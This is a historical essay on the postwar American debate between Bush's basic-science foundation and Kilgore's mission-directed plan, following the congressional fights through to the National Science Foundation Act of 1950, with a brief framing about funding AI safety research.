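# Basic-science grants or mission agencies: the postwar dispute over government research funding and its bearing on AI safety

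## Government research funding at the end of the Second World War

At the end of the Second World War, the United States had to decide how its government would pay for scientific research in universities. One plan was an independent foundation that would support basic science and let scientists choose what they studied. Congress created a modified version of it, the National Science Foundation (NSF), in 1950. By then the Navy and other parts of the government had been funding much of the same science for several years, for their own purposes. The dispute between these two approaches was never fully settled, and it has resurfaced now that governments have begun to fund AI safety research and must decide how to do so. That research covers making AI systems behave as intended, understanding them, and measuring and limiting the harm they could do.

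### University science before and during the war

Before 1940 the federal government ran dozens of scientific agencies but paid for very little research in universities. The main exception was agriculture, where federal money had supported work in state colleges for more than eighty years. Other professors who needed apparatus or an assistant sought money from their university's endowment, a state legislature, a private foundation or a company. *Science the Endless Frontier* (Bush, 1945), a report to the President, estimated that colleges and universities spent $31 million on scientific research in 1940, from all sources. Industry spent $240 million and the government $69 million, nearly all of it on practical problems. Bush admitted that these figures were rough, but other evidence also suggests that university research was poorly funded. His advisers found that a typical university science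 department spent 15 or 20 cents on equipment, materials and technical help for every dollar of researchers' pay, while the lowest-spending industrial laboratory in their small sample spent about 40 cents.

Lack of money was only one obstacle to large-scale government support for research. According to *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022), earlier attempts had stalled because scientists wanted autonomy and taxpayers wanted accountability for their money. As late as 1945, some small colleges told Bush's advisers that they opposed any federal subsidy, and one feared the kind of political control that had ruined German universities.

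In June 1940 Vannevar Bush, an engineer who headed the Carnegie Institution of Washington, persuaded President Franklin Roosevelt to set up a committee of civilian scientists to work on weapons. A year later it became part of a larger agency under Bush, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). From the outset, the scientists bought research from universities and companies instead of doing it themselves. Gross and Sampat count more than 2,500 contracts worth over $536 million by the middle of 1946. In 1943–44 alone, OSRD contracted for $90 million of research in universities and colleges. In 1938, these institutions had spent about $28 million on research in the natural sciences. The Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the Radio Research Laboratory at Harvard and the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins all worked under OSRD contracts.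 The money went where the strongest departments already were. The historian Blevins, writing in *Physics Today*, names MIT, the California Institute of Technology, Harvard and Columbia as the four largest academic and nonprofit contractors.

OSRD's contracts were unusually loose. The contractor agreed to investigate a given problem and deliver a final report by a certain date, but the contract did not specify a method. One historian whom Gross and Sampat cite called the arrangement "part contract and part grant". Contracts ran for short periods, such as six months, on the informal understanding that OSRD would extend them if the work went well. OSRD also paid a share of the university's overhead, which was new. The research it bought was overwhelmingly practical. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of Bush's senior colleagues, believed that the time for basic research is before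 a crisis, and that in wartime scientists had to exploit what they already knew.

### Why OSRD's closure forced a decision

OSRD's authority would lapse with the war, and Bush could find no permanent agency fit to take over its support of university science. If the government did nothing, universities would return to their prewar income, after prices had risen by about 27 per cent and the draft had all but stopped the training of young scientists. Bush estimated a shortfall of 150,000 bachelor's degrees in science and technology, and of some 17,000 advanced degrees by 1955. The 125 research universities that answered his advisers' survey wanted to spend $26 million a year more than before the war, but expected to find only $7 million of it from their usual sources. Because they were answering a possible patron, their figures are weak evidence of need, but better evidence that they had got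 used to working on a larger scale and did not want to stop.

The armed services also worried about losing the scientists who had given them radar. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *The Postwar Organization of Science*, the Secretaries of War and the Navy called forty senior military men to a conference on the problem in April 1944. A joint committee then recommended a permanent, independent federal board for military research. Because Congress might be slow to act, the committee also wanted a temporary board at once under the Academy, a private society of eminent scientists that advises the government. The temporary board had its members by February 1945, and the Army and Navy soon submitted projects. In late March the budget director, Harold Smith, warned Roosevelt that a board under a private society would be responsible to no part of the government, and Roosevelt forbade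 the services to transfer any money to it. The disagreement was over who should control the funds, which the Academy calls the foremost question of the period. Nobody in this episode objected to civilian scientists doing military research.

Roosevelt had meanwhile written to Bush on 17 November 1944, asking for advice on releasing the war's scientific results, continuing its medical research, and finding and training young scientists. The request that mattered most for the later dispute began, "What can the Government do now and in the future to aid research". According to Mazuzan (1994), in *The National Science Foundation*, Bush manoeuvred to have Roosevelt ask, partly to counter a rival plan from Senator Harley Kilgore. Bush's reply, sent to President Harry Truman in July 1945 after Roosevelt's death, proposed a single new civilian foundation.

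OSRD wound down before Congress had agreed on anything, and formally ended in December 1947. As it was closing, Time magazine reported that the military was prepared to spend between $135 million and $175 million on research, compared with a prewar research budget of about $30 million for all American universities. The comparison overstates the change, because much of the military money was for applied work and not all of it would go to universities. Still, the Army planned to spend $90 million, and the third of that meant for basic research would alone have roughly matched what the universities used to spend on the natural sciences.

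### The terms of the argument

In basic research, which Bush's advisers also called pure research, a scientist tries to understand something without a particular practical use in view. Applied research is work on a stated practical problem. A physicist who studies the atomic nucleus is doing basic research, and one who improves a radar set is doing applied research, though many of the scientists who led the development of radar had previously studied the nucleus. The advisers, led by Isaiah Bowman, the president of Johns Hopkins University, added a third category, background research, which most later discussions leave out. It includes mapping, keeping weather records, measuring physical constants and setting standards for drugs. The aims and methods of such research are fairly clear in advance, so a government laboratory can plan the work and employ large teams.

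Bowman's committee warned that the boundaries between kinds of research were not clear-cut. A good deal of science is what people now call use-inspired basic research, which seeks basic understanding of a subject chosen because a practical problem requires it. Bush noticed that government scientists often pursued long, fundamental investigations for practical ends.

The committee nonetheless held that, under pressure for quick results and without deliberate safeguards, "applied research invariably drives out pure". Much of the case for a separate science foundation rests on that claim, but the committee's figures do not establish it. Between 1930 and 1940, research spending doubled in industry, nearly tripled in government, and grew by half in universities. Basic research was probably shrinking as a share of the total, but that does not mean it was being driven out. The committee also did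 not compare basic research inside a practical agency with similar research outside one.

A grant supports a researcher's own proposal, with few conditions on what the researcher must deliver. Under a contract, the government buys research on terms that may be strict or, as with OSRD, very loose. Whether funding is called a grant or a contract is therefore a poor guide to how much freedom a scientist has. In peer review, other researchers in the field judge proposals. A mission agency is a government body that funds research to serve its own duty, such as defence, health or energy. The Department of Agriculture was a mission agency long before the war.

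### Six questions about any research funder

The research labels "basic" and "applied" do not describe a funder very well, because a funder has to make several largely unrelated decisions. Six questions cover most of them.

1. Who chooses the problems? A funder can invite researchers to propose whatever interests them, or it can announce what it needs. There is room in between. OSRD's weapons divisions took ideas from the armed services, from Allied governments and from their own scientists, and Bush later recalled that most of the worthwhile programmes began where civilian specialists met officers who knew the problem in the field.

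2. Who picks the projects? Agreement on a problem does not settle which team should get the money. Peer reviewers may rank the proposals, or the decision may lie with a programme manager, an agency scientist with authority to choose and steer projects. It is also possible for nobody in Washington to pick. Bowman's committee suggested matching, almost automatically, whatever a university spent on research, and letting the university select the work. The committee conceded that critics could attack this as a way of keeping a few rich universities on top.

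3. On what terms does the funder give money, and for how long? OSRD's six months suited a war. For basic research Bush wanted the power to commit funds for five years or more. Terms also cover overhead and the ownership of inventions, which can decide whether anyone signs at all. Several companies refused the first wartime contracts because these let the government alone decide who would own the patents. The scientists in charge then offered a different clause, which gave the contractor the first right to a patent and the government a free licence for military use.

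4. To whom does the agency answer? It may be the President, Congress, the head of a department, or a board of scientists. The Academy's military research board lost its money over this question, whatever the merits of its projects.

5. May the researchers publish? For security, OSRD kept many groups from knowing what others were doing. Bush accepted this as an emergency measure and thought it slowed science down. Most of the wartime medical results, on the other hand, did appear in print.

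6. Will the funder itself use the results? An army that needs radar has reason to test a new set and put it into service, and it will find out whether the research worked. It will also be tempted to drop anything that does not promise to help soon. A science foundation escapes the temptation, but it depends on somebody else to notice a useful result and take it up.

OSRD's own Committee on Medical Research was a military programme in its purpose and its users, but it selected projects more like the science foundation that Congress had not yet created. It aimed to solve military problems such as malaria, infected wounds and lack of oxygen at high altitude, and the armed services would use the results. Most proposals, however, came from individual laboratories. More than thirty committees of outside medical scientists reviewed them and gave each a letter grade, and Gross and Sampat report that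 the Committee typically funded what the reviewers recommended. The money went out under contracts, not grants.

"Basic-science grants" refers to one set of answers to the question of how to fund research. Researchers choose the problems and their peers choose the projects. The money comes for years at a time with few conditions, from an agency somewhat independent of politicians. The results are open, and the funder has no use for them itself. In "mission funding", the agency chooses the problem and its own staff choose who will work on it, often under contract. The agency means to use the results, which may be a reason to keep them secret. Some of these choices affect others. Secrecy, for instance, shrinks the pool of people who can review a proposal. But most can be made and argued for separately. Showing that open publication speeds up science, for example, does not show that peer reviewers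 choose better projects than a programme manager does.

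## The Kilgore and Bush plans for a peacetime science agency, 1942–1945

By the summer of 1945 Washington had two plans for a peacetime science agency. Senator Harley Kilgore wanted the government to plan research around social and economic needs. Vannevar Bush wanted it to pay for basic research and leave most of the choices to scientists. Both men wanted federal support to continue after the war. Their plans overlapped more than their reputations suggest, since Kilgore would also have funded basic research and Bush would also have funded weapons research.

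### Kilgore's bills

Kilgore, a West Virginia Democrat, was a small-town lawyer and an ally of organised labour who admitted to "utter, absolute ignorance" of science and technology. The historian Kevles writes in *The Crisis of Contemporary Science* that Kilgore learned why both mattered from wartime hearings on mobilising the country's technical resources.

Kilgore's first bill, S. 2721, would have created an Office of Technological Mobilization. The hearings on it are in the Senate Committee on Military Affairs' *Technological mobilization* (1942). His second, S. 702 of 1943, would have created an Office of Scientific and Technical Mobilization, and the hearings on it fill the sixteen parts of the committee's *Scientific and technical mobilization*. The stated purposes of his third bill, S. 1297 of 1945, included promoting the useful arts and securing the national defence, according to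 the committee's *National Science Foundation* (1946).

In late 1942 TIME reported that the council of a new association of 73 engineering colleges had endorsed the first bill. The colleges had organised to join in war research, so they stood to gain from the bill.

Kilgore wanted federal research to serve public purposes. Kevles's examples are help for small business, pollution control and cheap electricity for rural areas. The agency would have supported both basic and applied research through grants and contracts, and the president would have named its director. In JSTOR Daily's *Science in War, Science in Peace*, the historian Wang explains that Kilgore's allies included liberal and left-wing scientists, who wanted presidential control so that the agency's goals would come from the democratic will.

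Industry, trade associations, scientists and the armed services all objected to the patent provisions of S. 702. The bill would have given the government ownership of inventions that came from work done with public money, facilities or staff since the declaration of a national emergency in 1941. Lawyers call this a title policy, because the government holds title to the patent. Under a licence policy, such as OSRD's wartime clause, the contractor keeps the patent and the government may use the invention without paying. S. 702 would have applied retroactively to the period when companies had signed contracts on licence terms.

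Kilgore also wanted to spread at least part of the money in every field across the country's regions, and to support the social sciences, which many people then saw as tools for sharing the benefits of technology more fairly. Historians usually treat Bush as the chief architect of postwar science policy, but the George W. Bush Presidential Center's *Building and sustaining U.S. preeminence in science and technology* argues that Kilgore, now almost unknown, deserves equal credit.

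### Bush's argument for basic research

The White House released Bush's report on 19 July 1945 to praise in scores of newspaper editorials, and in July 2026 it published a report responding to it. Bush began with things voters wanted. He hoped for full employment after the war and argued that the country would not achieve it by making the same goods at the same prices. He noted that in 1939 millions had worked in industries that did not exist at the end of the First World War, such as radio, air conditioning and plastics. On health, he pointed to the Army, whose death rate from disease had fallen from 14.1 per thousand in the First World War to 0.6 in the Second. On defence, he recalled how narrowly the Allies had beaten the German submarines and warned that the United States could not again rely on allies to hold off an enemy while it caught up.

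Bush believed that progress in all these areas depended on basic research, which he described as work "performed without thought of practical ends". Such work produces general knowledge that helps with many practical problems without fully solving any of them, and applied research then supplies the complete answer to a particular problem. He called this general knowledge "scientific capital", a fund that practical applications draw on, and thought industry would eventually stagnate if nobody replenished it. He wrote that the wartime advances in medicine had been possible only because earlier basic research had left a large backlog of data. Mills and Mills (2020) treat this idea as central to Bush's plans for postwar science, and note that his ideas were controversial in his day and still are.

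Bush thought it statistically certain that some fraction of basic research would prove highly useful, though nobody could tell in advance which investigations would. He expected progress against heart disease and cancer to come from subjects with no obvious connection to them. On this view, a funder should support research across many fields and let scientists follow their curiosity.

People now call this account the linear model of innovation, in which knowledge moves in one direction, from basic research to applied research and then to development and production. In Columbia University's *Science The Endless Frontier 1945-1995* (1994), the record of an anniversary conference, the political scientist Donald Stokes described this sequence as the popular picture of Bush's claim that basic research is the "pacemaker" of technology. *A Road Not Taken* (Backhouse and Maas, 2017) notes that historians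 have examined whether Bush's report affirmed a linear model at all.

Bush held that new products rest on discoveries from "the purest realms of science", but he did not think these discoveries would reach industry on their own. He wrote that some small firms never benefited from basic research, and he thought a proposal for "research clinics" to help them deserved study. He also listed finding better ways to move research into industrial practice among his agency's functions.

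Bush's case for a new agency has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Full employment, better health and national security require new products, treatments and weapons.
2. These draw on basic knowledge, so the supply of basic knowledge sets the pace.
3. The United States must now produce that knowledge itself. War has ravaged Europe, and a nation that relies on others for basic science will be slow in industry and weak in trade.
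4. Private money will not produce enough of it, because basic research is mostly not commercial and the universities' usual sources of income cannot keep up with the need.
5. Scientists produce it best in universities and research institutes, on subjects of their own choice and with steady support. An agency with other duties will neglect it.
6. Therefore Congress should create an independent agency to pay for it, run by people who understand research.

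### The foundation that Bush proposed

Bush called the agency the National Research Foundation and set five principles for it. It needed stable funds over a period of years. Its governors should be citizens chosen only for their interest in its work and their capacity to promote it. It should pay for research outside the government, by contract or grant, and run no laboratories of its own. The universities and institutes it funded should keep control of their policy, staff and methods and of the scope of their research. The foundation had to be responsible to the President and Congress.

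Nine unpaid members who held no other government post would direct the foundation. The President would appoint them for four-year terms, at least two each year, so a new president would usually need two or three rounds of appointments to name a majority. The members would choose the director. They would also appoint at least five people to each of the foundation's five divisions, after considering names from the National Academy of Sciences. Isaiah Bowman's committee had wanted even more independence. According to Stokes's account in the Columbia University record, it favoured a long-term endowment that Congress would replenish only at wide intervals. Bush instead had the foundation funded through the ordinary budget process.

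One of the five divisions, the Division of National Defense, would have supported long-range research on military problems, while the Army and Navy went on improving existing weapons. It would have had about five civilian members and one representative of each service. Congress would have funded it directly, and it could have started projects that no officer had requested. Bush argued that the services could not be expert in every field that modern war drew on. According to Kevles, he also believed that civilian scientists produced better innovations when they were independent of military control. A history from the National Academies Press reports that Bush and his colleagues thought any research organisation should have direct access to Congress for funds, and that no body with duties other than research should direct its work. The division would have protected long projects from officers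 who wanted quick results, but it would also have left the services free to ignore weapons they had not requested.

Bush had no preference for grants over contracts, and his proposed foundation could use either, even for basic research. It could also negotiate terms without inviting competitive bids. He reasoned that a research contract succeeds by adding to knowledge, which a low price does not measure. The foundation would pay institutions their actual costs without profit, in advance where necessary, and require less paperwork than other government contractors faced. Much of this came from OSRD, which had needed special wartime powers to work this way.

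Bush's budget shows how far the foundation would have been from a fund for pure science alone.

| Division | First year ($ million) | Share | Fifth year ($ million) | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Medical Research | 5.0 | 15% | 20.0 | 16% |
| Natural Sciences | 10.0 | 30% | 50.0 | 41% |
| National Defense | 10.0 | 30% | 20.0 | 16% |
| Scientific Personnel and Education | 7.0 | 21% | 29.0 | 24% |
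| Publications and Scientific Collaboration | 0.5 | 1% | 1.0 | 1% |
| Administration | 1.0 | 3% | 2.5 | 2% |
| Total | 33.5 | 100% | 122.5 | 100% |

Military research would have received as much as the natural sciences in the first year, but its share would then have fallen because its budget would have doubled while theirs grew fivefold. Even the natural sciences money may have been partly for applied research, since elsewhere in the report Bush gave the same two amounts, $10 million rising to about $50 million, as the cost of basic research in universities and institutes together with "important applied research in the public interest". He called the budget very rough, but by the fifth year the natural sciences division alone would have spent more than all universities had spent on research in 1940.

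The education money would have supported 24,000 undergraduates and 900 graduate students at a time. In return, the students would have joined a National Science Reserve, and the government could have called them up for scientific work in a war or other emergency.

### Where Bush's argument is weakest

Bush's examples show that useful inventions drew on earlier science, but not that another dollar of basic research would have done more good than another dollar of development. Penicillin suggests the opposite. By Bush's own account, the drug reached the troops in time because the government coordinated its development, which took a fraction of the time it otherwise would have. He also did not estimate how much basic research proves useful, or how soon. His argument therefore supports spending something on basic research, but Congress could not use it to judge whether $50 million was too much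 or too little.

Practical work can also lead to basic research. Wartime radar work at MIT included basic research on microwaves, and Kevles describes a postwar laboratory there, funded by all three armed services, that extended this research. Stokes objected to Bush's account on similar grounds, citing the rise of microbiology. Bush had noticed such work in government agencies but gave it little weight when he argued for a new agency. If a practical need can prompt good basic research, a funder does not have to ignore practical needs to get it.

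Bush's warning that applied work drives out pure work has a plausible mechanism. An operating agency has to show tangible results, so when money is short its managers will tend to protect the work that produces them. Stokes likened the claim to Gresham's law, the rule that bad money drives out good. As evidence, Bush wrote that industry had learned the lesson "many years ago", but he did not name a company. He also cited the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics as a model, a government body that had promoted basic research on flight for thirty years. Its record supports his case for keeping research separate from the Army and Navy. It also suggests that an agency can sustain basic research for decades on a subject chosen for its practical importance.

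Bush's own foundation would have housed military and basic research together. He wanted Congress to earmark money for each division, which would have stopped the defence division from spending the physicists' budget. A mission agency could adopt the same safeguard, so the danger Bush described is a better argument for separate budgets than for a separate agency. Stokes doubted that the foundation could have kept its basic research free of practical aims, because he thought that trying to meet all the government's scientific needs would have put it under "intolerable pressure".

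Bush's claim that the country paying for research gains from it is harder to defend. Other countries can read published science without paying for it, and Bush himself said that American mechanics in the nineteenth century had built largely on European discoveries. He argued that the situation had since changed. The state of Europe in 1945 was a good reason to fear a shortage of new science, but the country that made up the shortage would not necessarily keep the benefits. Bush wanted the government to promote the international flow of scientific information, and he expected foreign scientists to rediscover in time whatever Americans kept secret. A better defence of his claim is that research trains students, many of whom will work in the country that trained them, and that active scientists are quicker to understand and use what others publish. If this is how the country gains, Bush's scholarships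 were as important as his research funds.

Bush wanted people who understood "the peculiarities of scientific research" to run the foundation. Expertise is a strong reason to let specialists judge whether a laboratory can do good work, but a much weaker reason to let them decide how much money should go to medicine and how much to physics, which is partly a choice between public purposes. The foundation's nine members would have proposed those amounts to the President, though Congress would still have voted the money.

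Bush also asked Congress to relax the law on conflicts of interest. His proposal would have let members of the foundation and its divisions keep private jobs, unless they were paid by a profit-making institution that received money from a division they dealt with. Because universities are not profit-making, a professor could have served on the division that funded his own university. Bush thought that hardly anyone with a private job would serve under the existing law, and he may have been right. He denied that he wanted to put science beyond the control of elected government. According to JSTOR Daily, he told Congress in 1947 that the foundation should be fully responsible to it, but President Truman vetoed that year's bill because he judged that it did not meet this standard.

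### The case for Kilgore's plan

Kilgore's provisions also fit together as an argument for an agency under the president that plans its research and keeps the patents. Taxpayers pay for the research because they expect public benefits. Some of the people who need those benefits most, such as farm families without electricity, are unprofitable customers, so companies won't reliably work on their problems, and neither will scientists who follow their own curiosity. Which problems come first is a political choice, and voters should be able to remove whoever makes it. If a company can patent the results, taxpayers may pay for the research again in the price of the product.

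Research is easiest to plan when somebody already knows roughly what to look for. Bush's argument for free inquiry is strong when the useful discovery may come from an unrelated field, because planning is then much harder. But he accepted more planning than Kevles allows. Kevles writes that Bush's report rejected aiming research at particular social or economic purposes, yet Bush listed military problems, agriculture, housing and public health among the areas that private money would neglect, and called for active government support of them.

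Bush thought that a free patent licence for government purposes would normally protect the public. Such a licence would let the Navy build a radar set without paying royalties, but it would not help a small manufacturer who wanted to sell one. Public ownership could help the manufacturer if the government let any firm use the invention. However, companies with valuable knowledge may refuse to take part on those terms, as several did early in the war. This is less of a problem with universities, which have no product lines to protect. Bush would have let the foundation demand ownership in special cases, so the practical difference between the two plans was their default rule.

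Bush believed that a few very able people produce most of the progress in a scientific field, and Kevles thinks he had considerable justification. If so, giving every region an equal share of research money would prevent some discoveries. But Kilgore wanted to distribute only part of the money this way, and Bush's advisers on scholarships gave a good argument for doing so. They wrote that nobody can pick out future scientific leaders early, so the country should give a large group a chance and select again at each stage. Much the same is true of university departments, because a department without equipment cannot show what it could do.

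Kevles also says that Bush's report made no mention of the geographical distribution of research funds, which is not quite right. Bush wanted to build up weaker medical schools, especially in regions without strong medical research, and he wanted the foundation to be free to support institutions with latent talent.

The two men were further apart on the social sciences. Bush called them "likewise important" but read Roosevelt's questions as about the natural sciences, and he warned against expanding the natural sciences at the expense of other studies. According to Kevles, however, he regarded the social sciences as shoddy and little more than political propaganda. A president who controlled their funding might favour convenient conclusions, a danger in any field that bears on policy. But a president can appoint an agency's director without choosing its projects, so Kilgore's demand for accountability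 did not require politicians to pick the research.

### The two plans compared

| Question | Kilgore's bills | Bush's foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the problems? | The government, to meet social and economic needs | Mostly scientists; the foundation itself could start defence research and some other projects |
| Who picks the projects? | The agency, which would spread part of the money across regions | The nine members, on the advice of the divisions; institutions would control the work itself |
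| On what terms, and for how long? | Grants and contracts; the government would own inventions | Grants and contracts at cost, for five years or more where possible; the government would normally get only a free licence |
| To whom does the agency answer? | The president, who would name the director | The President and Congress, through nine presidential appointees who would name the director |
| May researchers publish? | Public ownership would stop contractors from keeping inventions to themselves | Yes, with encouragement; military research would stay secret |
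| Will the funder use the results? | Partly, in public programmes | Mostly not; the armed services would use the defence results |

Under Bush's plan, the agency's divisions would have recommended how to divide research programmes among institutions and periodically reviewed the quality of the work. Each university would have decided who did its research and how. Bush did not describe peer review of individual proposals, the practice people now associate most closely with the agency Congress eventually created.

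## The fight in Congress and the founding of the National Science Foundation, 1945–1950

Congress took almost five years after Bush's report to create a science foundation. Ramzanali (2026), in *Congress Should Break Up the National Science Foundation*, counts about 42 bills over eight years and describes the fight as largely a proxy for how much influence the president should have over the agency. Legislators also disagreed about patents, regional shares, social science and military research. They eventually found wording loose enough for both sides on most of these issues, but loose wording could not settle who would appoint the director.

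| Year | Main bill | Who would control the director | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | Magnuson's S. 1285 | A board of scientists | No vote |
| 1945 | Kilgore's S. 1297 | The president | Gave way to a compromise |
| 1946 | Kilgore and Magnuson's S. 1850 | The president | Passed the Senate, died in a House committee |
| 1947 | Smith's S. 526 | The board or its executive committee | Passed both houses, vetoed |
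| 1948 | Smith's S. 2385 | The president | Passed the Senate, never reached the House floor |
| 1950 | S. 247 | The president, after hearing the board | Became law |

### Rival bills and a failed compromise, 1945–1946

Senator Warren Magnuson, a Democrat from Washington state, introduced a bill based on Bush's report on the day the White House released it. Bush's staff had drafted the bill, and nobody had consulted Kilgore. According to Blevins (2020), in *NSF and postwar US science*, Kilgore reportedly felt "double-crossed", and he introduced his own bill the following Monday.

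The two men's disagreements about patents and control carried over into the bills. Kilgore's bill now guaranteed public access to every patentable discovery made with public money, and it reduced the board to an advisory role. The National Academy of Sciences notes that neither bill addressed the social sciences, which soon became another point of dispute.

At Senate hearings that autumn, Bush, Conant and other OSRD leaders opposed a politically appointed director. Frank Jewett, the Academy's president and a close wartime colleague of Bush, opposed any foundation at all. Bush later recalled that Jewett thought Bush had "gone berserk". Jewett feared federal control of universities and thought the Academy's research council could do the job.

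Scientists then formed two rival committees. Isaiah Bowman set up one to support Bush's report, and it antagonised Truman by resisting a director appointed by the president. The chemist Harold Urey and the astronomer Harlow Shapley gathered more than two hundred colleagues, including Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi, in the other, which sought a compromise.

Kilgore and Magnuson agreed on a joint bill, S. 1850, in February 1946. Kilgore got an administrator responsible to the president and a reserved share of research money for land-grant colleges and other tax-supported universities. In return, he accepted exceptions to his patent rule. The bill made support for the social sciences depend on a survey of their place in the foundation, but the Senate removed even that provision at the last minute. Jewett called the bill "Kilgore raised to the nth power", but Bowman's committee and the Urey–Shapley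 group both backed it.

In May, however, Representative Wilbur Mills of Arkansas introduced a slightly altered version of Magnuson's original bill, and Bush told a House committee that he had seen no better legislation for the purpose. The Senate passed the compromise bill in July by 48 votes to 16, according to the National Science Foundation's legislative history, but the House committee let both bills die. Bush's testimony probably mattered, because the compromise depended on his allies' support.

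### The 1947 bill and Truman's veto

By early 1947 most organised scientists no longer insisted that the board choose the director. When representatives of almost seventy scientific societies voted on the question that February, 63 per cent favoured a director appointed by the president. Another 18 per cent favoured a large board that would choose the director, and 18 per cent favoured a small board like that of the new Atomic Energy Commission.

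The leading bill, S. 526, came from Senator H. Alexander Smith and at first followed Bush's design. The societies' committee offered to support it if it let the president appoint the director. The Senate made that change, added a provision to distribute part of the money by region, and passed the bill by 79 votes to 8. Members of the two houses removed both amendments when they reconciled their versions. Mazuzan thinks Congress should have known better, since officials from the Bureau of the Budget had already explained Truman's position to its committees. Time magazine nonetheless reported the bill's passage as "the happy end of a two-year fight" for Bush.

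Truman pocket-vetoed the bill on 6 August, leaving it unsigned after Congress had adjourned. He began his message with regret, because he wanted a foundation (Truman Library, 1947). He objected mainly that the bill would have put national policy and large public funds under people who were "essentially private citizens". He wrote that the foundation would be "divorced from control by the people" to a degree that implied "a distinct lack of faith in democratic processes".

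As Truman described the plan, the president would appoint the foundation's 24 part-time members, who had to meet only once a year. They would elect nine members to an executive committee, which had to meet six times a year and would normally appoint the director. Two part-time boards would therefore stand between the president and the director. The Constitution makes the president responsible for carrying out the laws, and Truman argued that he could not do so through an official he had not chosen and could not hold to account. The director would also chair a committee to coordinate research across departments that did answer to the president.

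Truman also objected to a conflict of interest. Most of the members would work for institutions eligible for the foundation's grants, and people would suspect favouritism however honest the members were. He wanted eminent scientists to advise full-time officials instead of holding the power themselves.

On accountability, Bush replied that the foundation would be responsible to Congress. According to JSTOR Daily, he also wanted it to follow normal executive procedures, except for a few that might obstruct its funding. Mazuzan writes that Bush feared any other arrangement would let politicians control which research the agency supported. On conflicts of interest, Bush could cite the experience of OSRD, which he had told Truman in June 1945 could not have worked without leading scientists serving as volunteers.

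Bush's reply was better on expertise than on accountability. Congress could punish a director's mistake by cutting the foundation's budget, but that would also punish the scientists it funded. OSRD's record also counts against the claim that good science needs a director independent of the president, because OSRD had been part of the White House organisation. Bush's supporters could answer that a president at war has little reason to meddle in radar research but might meddle in research on housing or public health. Their worry was reasonable, but a fixed term for the director or a board with power over individual grants could have addressed it while leaving the appointment to the president.

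Congress had faced a similar choice over atomic energy. An early bill, based on a draft by Bush, Conant and a colleague, proposed a part-time commission that would appoint its own administrator. Scientists from the atomic laboratories campaigned against it, mainly because of its secrecy rules and the role it allowed the military. The bill that replaced it called for full-time commissioners appointed by the president. Truman signed that bill as the Atomic Energy Act a year before he vetoed the science bill.

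### The Steelman report and the final compromise

Truman had meanwhile asked his assistant John Steelman to survey the country's research. Steelman's report, *Science and Public Policy*, appeared three weeks after the veto. Truman's statement on it (Truman Library, 1947) endorsed a foundation with "recognized democratic controls". The report recommended that industry, universities and government together spend at least 1 per cent of national income on research and development by 1957. In late 1948 Emanuel Piore, a physicist who directed physical sciences at ONR, discussed the need for more basic research. His *Investment in Basic Research* gave Steelman's recommendation as an eventual $250 million a year.

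Steelman proposed a director appointed by the president and a part-time advisory board, with half its members from inside the government. He accepted the other agencies' role in funding research, so the foundation would support basic and medical research that they did not cover. It would also award scholarships and help universities expand their laboratories. Bush, by contrast, had designed an agency to take over most federal support for university science.

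After the veto, Shapley and a group that included Conant and Karl Compton, another OSRD leader, accepted that Truman would have to appoint the director. Members of Congress and presidential advisers worked out a new bill on that basis, and the Senate passed it by voice vote in May 1948. A House committee approved a similar version, but it never reached the House floor. By then, the main obstacles were the coming election and Congress's work on inflation and aid to Europe, rather than the dispute over control.

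The Senate passed the same text again in 1949 as S. 247. A House committee rewrote its own version and concluded that it met Truman's objections. According to the National Science Foundation's chronology, the House approved this version by 247 votes to 126 on 1 March 1950. Both houses accepted a reconciled text in April. Truman signed it on 10 May and announced it from the back of a train in Pocatello, Idaho. In his signing statement, reproduced by the Truman Library (1950), he said there had never been significant disagreement about the objective, only about the means. Jewett was one of the few who had disagreed about the objective.

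### What the Act settled

The *National Science Foundation Act of 1950* divided control between a director and a National Science Board of 24 part-time members. The president appointed all of them with the Senate's consent. The board could recommend candidates for director, but the president did not have to choose one of them and could remove the director before the six-year term ended. Truman, and Kilgore before him, had wanted the president to have this control over the director.

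The board received much more than the advisory role Truman had proposed. It held the foundation's legal authority and set its policies, and the director could not award a research contract or fellowship without the board's prior approval. Members could keep their outside jobs, and a university could still receive money while one of its professors sat on the board. The Act expressly provided for removing the director but not the board's members. President Trump dismissed the members in April 2026.

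On the other disputes, Congress mostly left the decision to the new agency.

- **Patents.** Each contract had to protect both "the public interest" and the "equities" of the researcher or institution. The foundation could work out for itself what that meant, so Kilgore lost his rule of public access.
- **Regional shares.** The foundation had to "avoid undue concentration" of research and education, but no region or type of university had a right to a share. Fellowships went by ability alone, with geography as a tie-breaker between equally able candidates.
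- **Social science.** The Act listed the mathematical, physical, medical, biological and engineering sciences, followed by "other sciences". The foundation could read the social sciences into that phrase, but did not have to.
- **Military research.** Bush's defence division disappeared. The foundation could support specific military projects only at the request of the Secretary of Defense, so it lost the power to start work that no officer had asked for.

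Kilgore also lost his broad programme of applied research for social needs, since the foundation's general power covered only basic research. Bush kept the emphasis on basic research, the ban on the foundation running laboratories, and its freedom to use grants or contracts without competitive bidding. He did not get a guarantee of stable funds, because Congress would decide in each appropriation whether money could remain available for several years.

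Congress also required the foundation to develop a national policy for basic research and to evaluate other federal agencies' research programmes, duties that no small agency could easily perform. The Bureau of the Budget wanted it to do both, partly to help decide what to cut. The first director, Alan Waterman, who came from ONR, expected larger and older agencies to resent being evaluated. He argued that the law gave him too little authority over them, and concentrated on supporting university research.

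### First budgets and first grants

U.S. Congress (1950) limited the foundation to $500,000 in its first fiscal year, which ended in June 1951, and to $15 million a year after that. Bush had proposed more than $30 million for the first year alone. Congress first appropriated only $225,000, enough to set up an office. Time's *Basic Director*, an article on Waterman's appointment, suggested that Congress might allow the full $15 million the next year. The foundation asked for nearly that much and received $3.5 million.

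At ONR, Piore's division alone was spending about $20 million a year on basic research in 1948, and the Navy planned to keep its basic-research spending near that level. At that rate, the foundation's first appropriation would have paid for about four days of the division's work, and its first full budget for about nine weeks. Even the legal ceiling on the foundation's budget, which lasted until 1953, was lower than the division's annual spending had been.

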